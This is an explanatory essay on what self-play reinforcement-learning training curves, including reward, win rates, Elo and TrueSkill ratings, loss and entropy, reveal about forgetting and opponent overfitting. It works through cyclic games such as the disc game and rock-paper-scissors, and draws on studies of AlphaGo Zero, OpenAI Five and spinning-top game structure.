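# What training curves show about forgetting and opponent overfitting in self-play reinforcement learning

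## Self-play training and the curves it produces

Self-play trains a game-playing program against copies or earlier versions of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and trained until it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months and then beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five.

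Nobody can watch all the games in a run of that length, so developers watch curves that plot a reward, a win rate or a rating against training time. They take a rising curve as evidence that training works, and sometimes also as evidence that the program has kept its old skills and has not become too specialized. Whether a curve supports these conclusions depends on what it plots and who the opponents were.

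### Policy, reward, update

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. It chooses actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network (OpenAI Five's had about 159 million adjustable parameters). The developer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to outcomes. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that this function specifies the goal but not the behaviour. Learning means changing the parameters to increase the expected total reward. After a batch of games, the training algorithm compares the results with the agent's estimates, then makes actions that did better than expected more probable and the others less probable. This adjustment is called an update, and a run consists of a very large number of small updates.

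### Some terms from game theory

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *ELO Rating System*, a documentation page from the game-software company Unity, gives the example of a point in tennis, which counts as +1 for the winner and −1 for the opponent. The rewards used in training do not always have this property by default. Berner and colleagues rewarded their agent for gold, kills and destroyed buildings as well as for winning, and had to subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's so that the two teams' rewards cancelled out.

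An agent's win rate against an opponent is the share of their games that it wins, commonly with a draw counted as half a win. By this count, a chess program with 18 wins, 26 draws and 56 losses in 100 games scores 31%. A win rate always depends on both the agent and the opponent.

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed strategy. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, paper a quarter and scissors a quarter, and that a win earns one point and a loss costs one. The best response is to play paper every time, which earns 0.25 points per game on average but loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors.

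A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by choosing each move a third of the time, because neither can then change the average result of zero by switching alone. An agent's exploitability is how much a best response gains against it beyond the value of the game. It is 0.25 for the player above who favors rock and zero for the even mixture.

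### The loop

Self-play is attractive because it supplies opponents of the right strength at every stage of training. An agent learns little from opponents it always beats or always loses to. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated bodies to wrestle and take penalty kicks, argues that an agent facing others of its own level always has a suitable task, without anyone having to design a curriculum.

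Each iteration of the training loop begins with games between the current network and an opponent, and the system records the positions, actions and results. In AlphaGo Zero, one iteration consisted of 25,000 games, at about 0.4 seconds per move.

OpenAI Five and the wrestlers were both updated with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that follows the recipe above but limits how far one round of updates can usefully push the probability of any action. AlphaGo Zero instead chose each move with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. Training then pulled the network's move probabilities towards those of the search and taught the network to predict the winner.

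The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a frozen copy of the agent. AlphaGo Zero saved one every 1,000 training steps, and OpenAI Five added the current agent to its pool of past opponents every 10 iterations. Checkpoints require only storage space, and they are the only record of how the agent used to play.

Last, the system chooses the next opponent. The simplest rule is to always use the latest version of the agent. This is called naive self-play, or "vanilla" self-play in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024). AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero for chess, shogi and Go, followed this rule. It kept one network, updated it continually and generated games with the latest parameters (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). AlphaGo Zero had instead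 generated games with the best checkpoint so far, which was replaced only when a new checkpoint beat it.

Other systems choose opponents from an opponent pool, a set of checkpoints and sometimes other agents, to try to preserve old skills. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest self and 20% against past versions, picking each past version with probability proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where $q_i$ was that version's quality score. A past version's score fell when it lost to the current agent and stayed the same when it won, so the system gradually stopped picking opponents that had become easy to beat. In off-the-shelf tools, such choices are settings in a file. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes one setting for the number of training steps between saved opponents and another for the share of games played against the latest model.

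### What each curve plots

Episode reward is the total reward the agent collects in one game, averaged over recent games. In zero-sum self-play, the two sides' rewards cancel, so their average stays at zero throughout training. Unity's *Using TensorBoard to Observe Training* says that episode reward should increase in a successful session, but that can't happen to this average. Unity's page on ratings says more generally that the reward depends entirely on the opponent's skill and may not be a meaningful measure of progress.

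A self-play reward curve can rise simply because the agents have learned to finish the game. In one of the races that Bansal and colleagues set up, the winner gets +1000 and the loser −1000, but both get −1000 if neither reaches its goal. The average competition reward per agent therefore rises from −1000 when every game has no winner to 0 when every game has one.

Reward also differs from winning wherever the developer rewards intermediate achievements. The OpenAI team found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version, but the reward curve would have barely changed.

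Win rate against the current self is the share of games that one seat wins when the same network plays both seats. If the game is symmetric, the expected value is 50% throughout training. A departure from 50% points to a seat advantage, a bug or too few games. In asymmetric games, such as a kicker against a goalkeeper, the curve tracks the balance between the two roles, and it can stay level while both improve or both get worse.

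Win rate against the previous checkpoint measures an agent's recent improvement. AlphaGo Zero used a similar test to decide which checkpoints to promote. Each new checkpoint played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. The margin was meant to avoid promoting checkpoints because of noise. With 400 games the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a checkpoint exactly as good as the incumbent would still pass about one time in forty. Because the baseline improves with every promotion, steady progress appears as a flat line above 50%, and a rising line would mean that each improvement is larger than the one before.

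Win rate against a pool averages results over many opponents. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), which presents a Go program called QZero, the progress curve comes from continual games between the latest network and a pool of its past versions. The stated reason is that this is simpler and takes less compute than calculating ratings. If such a pool grows during the run, the same win rate represents different levels of play early and late in training, because the later average includes stronger opponents.

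A fixed pool of opponents avoids that. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, evaluates frozen checkpoints against an unchanging set of opponents, with 200 rallies per pairing. When the win rate is near 50%, that many rallies leave an uncertainty of about ±7 percentage points, so small changes in a curve may be noise.

Win rate against fixed scripted opponents measures an agent against players that come from outside the training run and never learn, such as a random mover, a hand-written program, or a commercial engine at a set difficulty. During the training described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the current agent regularly plays 512 games against an opponent that makes uniformly random moves, half of them from each seat. Weak opponents are poor measures because many different agents beat them equally well.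 *Syllabus* (2024), which presents a software library for ordering training tasks, compares three rules for choosing opponents in a small tag game and finds no difference between them against a fixed random agent. The rules may have been equally good after 4,000 updates, or the random agent may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

Strong yardsticks bring complications of their own, as a case from computer chess shows. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports three late checkpoints of one run against the engine Stockfish, under two settings for how many positions the agent searched per move. (Stockfish, too, was stronger in the second setting.)

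| Checkpoint | Score at 64 searches | Score at 400 searches |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| 960 | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| 1020 | 33.0% | 44.0% |

The left column rises gently, while the other ends well below where it began. With 100 games per cell, either change could be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the agent got worse at deep search. But a developer who plotted only the left column would see the rise and miss the drop in the other column.

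### The Elo rating

The curve that readers most often see in publications is the Elo rating, a single strength number fitted to match results. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, the model puts A's chance of winning at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The formula predicts a 50% win rate between players with equal ratings. Inverting it gives the rating gap for a win rate $p$, which is $400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a 70% win rate, the odds are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and their base-10 logarithm is 0.368, so the gap is about 147 points. Gaps of 100, 200 and 300 points correspond to win rates of about 64%, 76% and 85%. The predictions depend only on rating differences, so the zero point is a convention, and adding 1,000 to every rating changes no predictions.

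Rating gaps add up along a chain of players, so the model can predict results between players who have never met. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The gaps sum to 294 points, which gives A a predicted win rate of about 84% against C. The formula assumes that one number per player is enough, but A's actual win rate against C depends on the game and the players.

Two curves labeled "Elo" may be computed in quite different ways. Unity's toolkit updates ratings after each game. If two players both start at 1200, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner takes 16 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points from the loser, and the ratings become 1208 and 1192. A rating computed this way depends on which opponents the agent happened to face during training.

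*Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) rates agents after training by holding a large tournament among all checkpoints of all the methods it compares, then fitting all the ratings together with the initial agent set at 0. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on the video game StarCraft II, rates each new agent against a fixed set of reference agents whose ratings do not change. An agent that wins every game against them has no finite rating, and getting one requires stronger opponents.

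The method that takes the least computation is to chain together the results of the matches that decide whether each new network replaces the last. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) used this method for its training curve and acknowledged a clear upward bias. The bias probably arises because networks with lucky match results are more likely to be promoted, so the errors accumulate in one direction.

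OpenAI Five's published curve uses TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, in which a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to an 80% win rate. The team rated each version over 750 games against a set of 83 reference agents, with ratings from 0 (random play) to 254 (the version that beat the world champions). Most of the reference agents came from OpenAI Five's own training history. To get the most information per game, the team tried to avoid opponents more than 10 points away. A version rated 240 would thus seldom have played agents rated below 230, so its rating is based on games against agents of similar strength.

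### Loss and entropy

Two further curves involve no match results. Training loss is the quantity that the update tries to make small. For AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues write it as

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ the network's prediction of it, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the move probabilities from the search and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's own, and the last term discourages large parameters $\theta$. A low loss means that the network predicts its own games and its own search well. Those games change as the agent changes, so the target keeps moving, and the loss can go up in a healthy run. Unity's guide in fact tells developers to expect the value loss (the error in predicting future reward) to rise while the agent learns and to fall once the reward settles.

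Elo can also fall during training while the losses decrease as intended, as *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) found on a 5×5 version of Connect Four. The study attributes this to a bias in ratings computed during self-play and considers a final round-robin tournament more reliable.

Entropy measures how random the policy is. It is 2 bits when four moves are equally likely and zero when one move is certain. According to Unity, it should decrease slowly over a successful run, as the agent settles on moves it estimates to be good. Many systems give the agent a small bonus for randomness so that it does not settle too early, and the height of the curve depends partly on the size of that bonus. Low entropy shows that the agent strongly favors certain moves, but those moves may be bad.

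### The inference in question

Suppose a developer's run has gone well. The rating climbs for days without a dip, the win rate against the pool climbs with it, and entropy gradually falls. The developer concludes that the agent has neither forgotten anything nor overfitted to its opponents. Forgetting here means losing to a frozen opponent that an earlier checkpoint of the same run could beat. Overfitting means doing much better against opponents the agent met in training than against comparable ones it never met.

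People do treat a smooth, rising Elo curve as a sign that self-play training is going well. Presenting AlphaGo Zero's curve, Silver and colleagues wrote that learning had progressed smoothly, without the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" suggested in earlier literature. Unity tells its users that an agent's Elo should steadily increase in a proper training run. Yet both problems have long been associated with self-play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as a method that "famously suffers" from them. Berner and colleagues used older opponents in a fifth of their games, partly because they feared that the agent would otherwise forget how to play against a wide variety of opponents. Does a smooth, rising curve show that a run has avoided these problems?

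## Games in which beating each predecessor brings no overall improvement

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can keep beating its previous version without improving overall. An agent that always plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version wins every game against the one before it, but after three changes the agent is back where it started. Go and StarCraft may contain some of the same cyclic structure, and the more they contain, the less a developer can trust a rising training curve as evidence of overall improvement.

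### Splitting a game into two parts

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) puts this into mathematical form. It describes a game by a function $\phi(v,w)$ of two agents, such as two settings of the same network's parameters. The function is positive if $v$ tends to beat $w$, negative if $v$ tends to lose, and zero if they are even. It is antisymmetric, meaning that $\phi(v,w) = -\phi(w,v)$, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The simplest choice of $\phi$ is the probability that $v$ wins minus one half, so a 70% win rate gives 0.2. Another is the log odds of $v$ winning, the scale on which Elo ratings work.

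In a transitive game, one strength number per agent settles who beats whom. Balduzzi and colleagues use a strict version, in which the margin is the difference between two strengths:

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

Margins then add up along a chain. If $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_T$ are the successive checkpoints of a run, the strengths in between cancel and

$$\phi(v_T, v_0) = \phi(v_T, v_{T-1}) + \dots + \phi(v_1, v_0).$$

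In a transitive game, each agent has a single rating, and the difference between two agents' ratings determines the expected result. An agent that beats its predecessor at every step therefore beats every earlier version too, and its margin over the first one keeps growing. The Elo model treats the log-odds of a win as proportional to the difference in ratings, so it can predict results between players who have never met.

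In a cyclic game, losses to some agents balance every agent's wins against others. The average margin of each agent over the whole population is zero:

$$\int \phi(v,w)\,dw = 0 \quad \text{for every } v.$$

Calling one agent in such a game stronger than another makes little sense, because improving against some opponents means getting worse against others.

Few games are purely one or the other. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one, and the main step is short. Let $f(v)$ be the average margin of $v$ against the whole population, and treat it as $v$'s strength. Subtract the margins that these strengths predict, which leaves

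$$c(v,w) = \phi(v,w) - \bigl(f(v) - f(w)\bigr).$$

The remainder $c$ is cyclic because $c(v,w)$ averages to zero over all opponents $w$. In that average, the first term gives $f(v)$, the second cancels it, and only the average of $f$ over the population remains. This is zero because it counts every pairing twice with opposite signs.

To illustrate the split, suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Averaging each agent's margins, including its zero margin against itself, gives strengths of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

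| Pair | Actual margin | Predicted from strengths | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B against C | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| A against C | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The last column is a weak game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The actual results contain no cycle and rank the three A, B, C, so a game can have a cyclic part that is too small to reverse any result. A game can also have a consistent ranking without additive margins. In *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) prove that Elo fails to extract the transitive part of some very simple games.

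The split also depends on which agents are in the population and how much weight each one has. Adding a fourth agent to the three above can change all the strengths. Chess therefore has no single cyclic share determined by its rules alone.

Self-play relies on the transitive part of a game. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that it assumes an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. The basic training loop doesn't check this. In a transitive game the assumption holds, and self-play has the advantage of always supplying an opponent of the right strength.

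### Two runs in the disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a toy game to show how the assumption fails. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and the margin is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

This equals the product of the two agents' distances from the center and the sine of the angle from $v$ counterclockwise to $w$. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Agents on the same line through the center are evenly matched. The agent at the center is evenly matched with everyone, so it is the equilibrium, like the player who mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. Agents near the rim win and lose by large margins, like players who always choose the same move.

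Let the probability of winning be $\tfrac12 + \phi$ and the disc's squared radius be 0.5, so that the probabilities run from 0 to 1. The numbers below follow from the formula.

In the first run, the agent stays at a squared radius of 0.4 and moves 30 degrees clockwise between checkpoints. Its margin over its predecessor is 0.4 × sin 30° = 0.2, so it wins 70% of those games throughout training. Its result against an older checkpoint depends only on how far back that checkpoint is.

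| Checkpoints back | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 90.0% |
| 4 | 84.6% |
| 5 | 70.0% |
| 6 | 50.0% |
| 7 | 30.0% |
| 8 | 15.4% |
| 9 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 15.4% |
| 11 | 30.0% |
| 12 | 50.0% |

If a developer tests each checkpoint against the previous five, the average win rate stays at 79.9%, even though the agent loses 90% of its games to the version from nine checkpoints earlier. This is forgetting in the strict sense, because checkpoint 3 beat the frozen starting agent in 90% of games and checkpoint 9 loses to it in 90%.

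After twelve checkpoints the agent has completed the cycle and is identical to the one that started. If the developer computes ratings only from matches between neighboring checkpoints, each 70% result adds 147 Elo points, and the curve rises by about 1,770. A gap of that size implies that the new agent will lose about one game in 26,000 to the old one, but they are evenly matched. A rating fitted to a full tournament among the twelve distinct checkpoints would be the same for all of them, because each scores 50% overall.

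Testing every pair early in the run would not have revealed the problem, because among the first six checkpoints, which span 150 degrees, every later one beats every earlier one. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) states that the agents in a population have a consistent ranking if and only if the smallest convex shape containing them excludes the center of the disc. Here the ranking breaks down once the run has gone more than halfway around the disc, when checkpoint 7 loses 70% of its games to checkpoint 0. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent which looks dominated may always turn out to be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed, just as rock looks strictly worse than paper to someone who has never seen scissors.

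In the first run, the chained ratings climb but the win rates stay flat. In the second run, both climb. The agent still turns 30 degrees per checkpoint, but it also moves outward from a radius of 0.1 to 0.7 in 60 equal steps. The last column of this table gives the win rate of a best response, the opponent that does best against that checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | Radius | Agent's win rate against predecessor | Best response's win rate against agent |
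|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 50.6% | 57.8% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 53.0% | 67.7% |
| 30 | 0.40 | 57.8% | 78.3% |
| 45 | 0.55 | 64.9% | 88.9% |
| 60 | 0.70 | 74.2% | 99.5% |

The win rate against the predecessor rises smoothly, and would end at 74.5% if the steps outward were finer. The average win rate against the last five checkpoints rises from 51% to 85%, and the chained Elo rating rises by more than 4,000 points. Over the same period, however, the agent goes from hard to exploit to almost totally exploitable. Sixty turns of 30 degrees make exactly five laps, so the final agent is on the same line through the center as the first and wins 50% of the games between them.

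The curves rise because the agent's style becomes more extreme during training. This makes it beat the opponents it counters more heavily, but also lose more heavily to those that counter it. The curves show only the wins because the developer tests only against recent checkpoints, all of which the agent counters.

### Why gradient learning circles

Ordinary gradient learning follows paths like these two, though one might expect a sensible algorithm to find the center of the disc, where no opponent can beat it.

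Suppose the agent at $v$ trains against a frozen copy of itself, $w$. It moves in the direction that increases its margin fastest, which for this game is $(w_2, -w_1)$. Since the copy starts at the same point as the agent, this direction is $(v_2, -v_1)$, at right angles to the line from the center to the agent. The training loop then replaces the copy with the new version, the direction of improvement turns a little, and the agent again moves at right angles to that line. In the limit of infinitely small steps, it traces a circle, as in the first run. It never moves toward the center, because doing so gains nothing against the current opponent.

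Each real step has a finite size and follows a straight line, so it lands slightly outside the circle. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the squared radius by $1 + \eta^2$. If the agent covers each 30 degrees in a thousand small steps, the radius grows by less than 1% over 60 checkpoints. With four large steps per 30 degrees, it would grow nearly eightfold if there were enough room. Coarse updates therefore produce an outward spiral like the second run's, but with a radius that grows geometrically.

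Two separate learners can also cycle without improving overall. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) explains this by analogy with physics. In a simple class of zero-sum games, the players' combined gradient conserves a quantity that behaves like energy, which keeps the players in orbit around the equilibrium.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a much more general result for a family of algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". A player using one of these algorithms adds up how well each action would have done so far and favors the actions with the highest totals, while a penalty term discourages it from committing entirely to one action. The family includes forms of gradient descent and the widely used multiplicative-weights method. The theorem applies to continuous-time learning in zero-sum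 games that, like rock-paper-scissors, have an equilibrium that uses every action.

The proof combines two facts. First, the learning process preserves volume in the space of accumulated payoffs, so a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Second, a certain measure of distance from the equilibrium stays constant along each path, so the players' strategies neither converge to the equilibrium nor move steadily away from it. Therefore, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalty terms.

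These players learn very well by the usual standard, regret, which is the average payoff the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight minus the average payoff the player did earn. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that regret shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ while play cycles, so a falling regret curve is no evidence that the players are converging.

The average of all the strategies played converges to equilibrium. But developers normally keep the last network, and averaging the parameters of many networks doesn't average their behavior.

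With steps of finite size, the orbit again tends to widen. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes how multiplicative weights moves out to the boundary of the strategy space, where players almost never use some of their actions, even if the equilibrium uses all of them. (One of the paper's own theorems on this leaves out classical rock-paper-scissors, which doesn't meet its conditions.)

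These results apply to games with simple payoffs, but a neural network's parameters affect its play in much more complicated ways. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) partly addresses this by proving that cycling occurs in a large class of games with more complicated payoffs, including a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' parameters pass through the S-shaped functions common in neural networks. None of these theorems covers PPO with a hundred million parameters, so whether such a run cycles is an empirical question.

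Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play in two games that are less artificial than the disc game, though chosen because they are strongly cyclic. In the first, Colonel Blotto, two players each secretly divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. The second is a continuous relative of Blotto. Given the same amount of training, self-play did worse than three methods that train new agents against mixtures of earlier ones.

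That comparison used only the final agent from self-play but all the agents produced by the other methods, which seems a bit unfair. When the researchers included all the self-play checkpoints too, self-play still came last in the continuous game, by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly overtook two of the three other methods. So the Blotto run had apparently produced many useful strategies that its final agent no longer had.

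### How cyclic real games are

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general picture of the strategies in games people like to play. The strategies are arranged by strength from bottom to top, and the width at each height shows how much strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They expect the resulting shape to be a spinning top. At the bottom are a few strategies that lose to all the others, which itself takes some skill. In the middle are a great many mediocre strategies that counter one another. The shape narrows towards the top because results between very strong players depend mostly on skill and less on style.

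"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can have extremely long cycles among strategies of intermediate skill, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, each player uses its opening moves to signal an identity number. Both players then look up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and play to bring about that result. The table can hold any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. The only limit is how much the players can signal while either of them could still win. In tic-tac-toe they can send about 5.58 bits each, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. In Go, they can fill their own halves of the board in any order, which conveys about 1,000 bits and gives a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

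Hardly any human would play this way, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem proves that Go contains long cycles but doesn't show whether training will ever come near them.

To measure the shape among more ordinary players, the researchers sort a set of strategies into clusters. They compute the equilibrium mixture and put all the strategies it uses into the first cluster, then remove those strategies and repeat the procedure with the rest. If one strategy beats all the others, it forms a cluster by itself. Rock, paper and scissors form a single cluster of three. The order of the clusters measures strength, and the size of each cluster gives the width at that level, which measures how cyclic the game is there.

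They applied this to nine games. Eight were board games, counting each board size separately: Hex on a 3×3 board, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and a version of tic-tac-toe in which making a line loses. The players for each were 2,000 search programs that differed in how far they looked ahead and how they made random choices. Some of them tried to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 per game on average. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used a table of results among 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

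All nine games showed the spinning-top shape, with the largest clusters at middling strength, but the clusters didn't shrink to nothing at the highest strength. Even on a 3×3 Go board, the strongest programs needed some variety in style.

A second experiment simulated learning within these tables of results. It started with a population of the $k$ weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with a strategy that beat the current population on average. If several strategies qualified, the simulation chose the weakest, to avoid making progress look easier than it is. With $k = 1$, this is a pessimistic version of naive self-play. Small populations cycled in all nine games. Above a critical size, almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. In the disc game, populations of every size kept cycling, while a population of one was enough in an artificial game that followed the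 Elo formula.

These results are weaker evidence about training a large network on a full-sized game than the paper's title suggests, and its supplement gives many of the reasons. Most of the boards were tiny, and the players on them were search programs, which may have quite different weaknesses from trained networks. The StarCraft agents were trained, but each new one was trained to beat the older ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues concede that the shape they found reflects AlphaStar's training as much as StarCraft itself.

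Random numbers also produce a spinning top. The supplement constructs a game by drawing each agent's strength from a bell curve and adding random noise to every pairing. Most agents then have middling strength, and the noise easily creates cycles among the many agents of similar strength. Finding a spinning top in a sample of real players might therefore show little more than that most of them were average.

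Some games don't fit this pattern. In Blotto and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, the clusters get larger as play improves, because a strong player has to mix many strategies to stay unpredictable. Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say that cycles often arise in games where players move simultaneously or can't see everything, such as poker and StarCraft. Developers have less reason to hope that cycles will fade in such games as the agent gets stronger.

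Human games offer a check that does not depend on artificial players. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion online games. They sorted players into rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and calculated its average score against every other band. They computed clusters as Czarnecki and colleagues had and counted cycles of length three. Both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and declined above that, which again looks like a spinning top. *JiangJun* (2023) used the same two measures on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and also found cycles in real play.

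The chess result is suggestive, but the method may have created part of the shape. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score predicted by the Elo formula, which never produces cycles. These gaps are presumably most common at the extremes, where there are few players, so the top and bottom would look narrow even if they weren't. The cycle count also treats any average above zero, however slight, as a win, so chance results between neighboring bands can add false cycles. And averaging over thousands of players in a band hides whether particular styles counter one another.

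### Where rising curves do track strength

There is still a good case for relying on training curves, even in games with cycles. Cycles matter only if they are large compared with the progress an agent makes, and in many games they may be small.

Suppose the cyclic part of a game never shifts the result of any pairing by more than 50 Elo points, and each new checkpoint beats the last 64% of the time, a 100-point lead. At least 50 of those points must come from real strength. The agent's lead over the version from ten checkpoints ago is then at least 450 points, a win rate of 93% or more, and it never loses to an earlier version more often than it wins. In such a game, a developer who sees a steady win rate against the predecessor can infer that the agent hasn't forgotten how to beat its past versions.

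In this example, the cyclic part is worth up to 300 points. At each checkpoint, the agent turns 30 degrees, as in the disc game, and gains 20 points of real strength. It has a 170-point advantage over its predecessor and wins 73% of their games. Against the version from nine checkpoints ago, it wins only 33%. But it beats every version more than 15 checkpoints old, because by then its real progress outweighs any cyclic disadvantage. The rising curve correctly shows that the agent is improving but overstates how much. Over twelve checkpoints, chained ratings would show a gain of 2,040 points, while the agent's actual advantage over its old self is 240. Many real runs may well be like this, with forgetting that comes and goes while the agent slowly gets better.

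Self-play's record in board games suggests that the transitive part is often large. AlphaZero always trained against its latest self and reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, which would be very surprising if beating the latest version brought no general improvement. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest this worked because an agent that looks ahead with a tree search already plays fairly well, so it starts in the upper part of the spinning top, where there are fewer cycles to get caught in. More direct evidence comes from *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), which found that naive self-play became steadily harder to exploit during training in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess, but not in Connect Four or Othello.

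The defense therefore depends on knowing how large the cyclic part is among the agents a particular run produces, and the usual curve doesn't show this. An agent that circles in the disc game beats its predecessor 70% of the time at every checkpoint, and so does an agent that gains 147 Elo points of real strength each time. To tell them apart, the developer has to play checkpoints against much older ones.

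## What a smooth or rising curve is evidence of

A curve is evidence against a failure only to the extent that it would have looked different if the failure had occurred. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If $F$ is the failure and $C$ is the curve that the developer sees, then

$$\frac{P(F \mid C)}{P(\text{not } F \mid C)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(C \mid F)}{P(C \mid \text{not } F)}.$$

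The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the curve is no evidence either way. Suppose a developer starts by thinking there is a 30% chance that a run has forgotten how to beat some earlier opponent, then sees a smooth, rising curve. If 90% of healthy runs and 80% of runs with forgetting produce such a curve, the developer's estimate should drop only to about 28%. If just 5% of runs with forgetting produced one, the estimate should drop to about 2%.

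These percentages are invented, but how a curve is calculated often shows whether its ratio is close to 1. Smoothness alone is weak evidence because each update is small, so an agent that loses an old skill usually loses it gradually and the curve stays smooth. A smooth curve mainly shows that no single update changed the agent's results abruptly.

### Scores against the current self and the previous checkpoint

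An agent's win rate against its current self stays near 50% by symmetry, whether the agent is improving, cycling through the same strategies or stuck. *PyTAG* (2024), which presents a library for training agents on tabletop games, reports win rates near 50% for most of its games and concludes that the self-play win rate gives little insight into progress.

Two separate learners can produce the same flat line while both improve, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 from *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen has to keep running to stay where she is. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) applies the idea to coevolution, in which simulated evolution improves two populations against each other. If predators get better at hunting while prey get better at escaping, the number of catches can stay the same.

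A level score can also mean that neither side is learning anything. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a study of teams of simulated hiders and seekers, argues that this ambiguity makes reward an insufficient measure. It describes ratings as more reliable for detecting improvement over past versions, but notes that they don't show whether an agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one. The researchers therefore tested particular abilities separately.

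The win rate against the previous checkpoint distinguishes improvement from stagnation, at least over one step. But a given win rate can be almost as likely when the agent is forgetting as when it isn't. In the disc game, the agent won 70% of its games against each predecessor while going all the way around a cycle, back to the strategy it started with.

### Weak opponents, loss and entropy

Once an agent wins nearly every game against a weak fixed opponent, the curve can barely show further changes in the agent's strength. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) reports Othello matches among three trained programs and a random mover, with 100 games per pair. Two of the programs each scored 97% against the random mover, but one of them beat the other 87% to 13%. If an agent in training declined from the strength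 of the better program to that of the weaker one, its curve against the random mover would stay at 97%.

The third program scored 100% against the random mover but lost 42% to 58% against one of the programs that had scored 97%. Three extra wins in 100 games could be luck, but when programs score this close to the maximum, such small differences are the only evidence the random-mover test gives a developer about which program is stronger.

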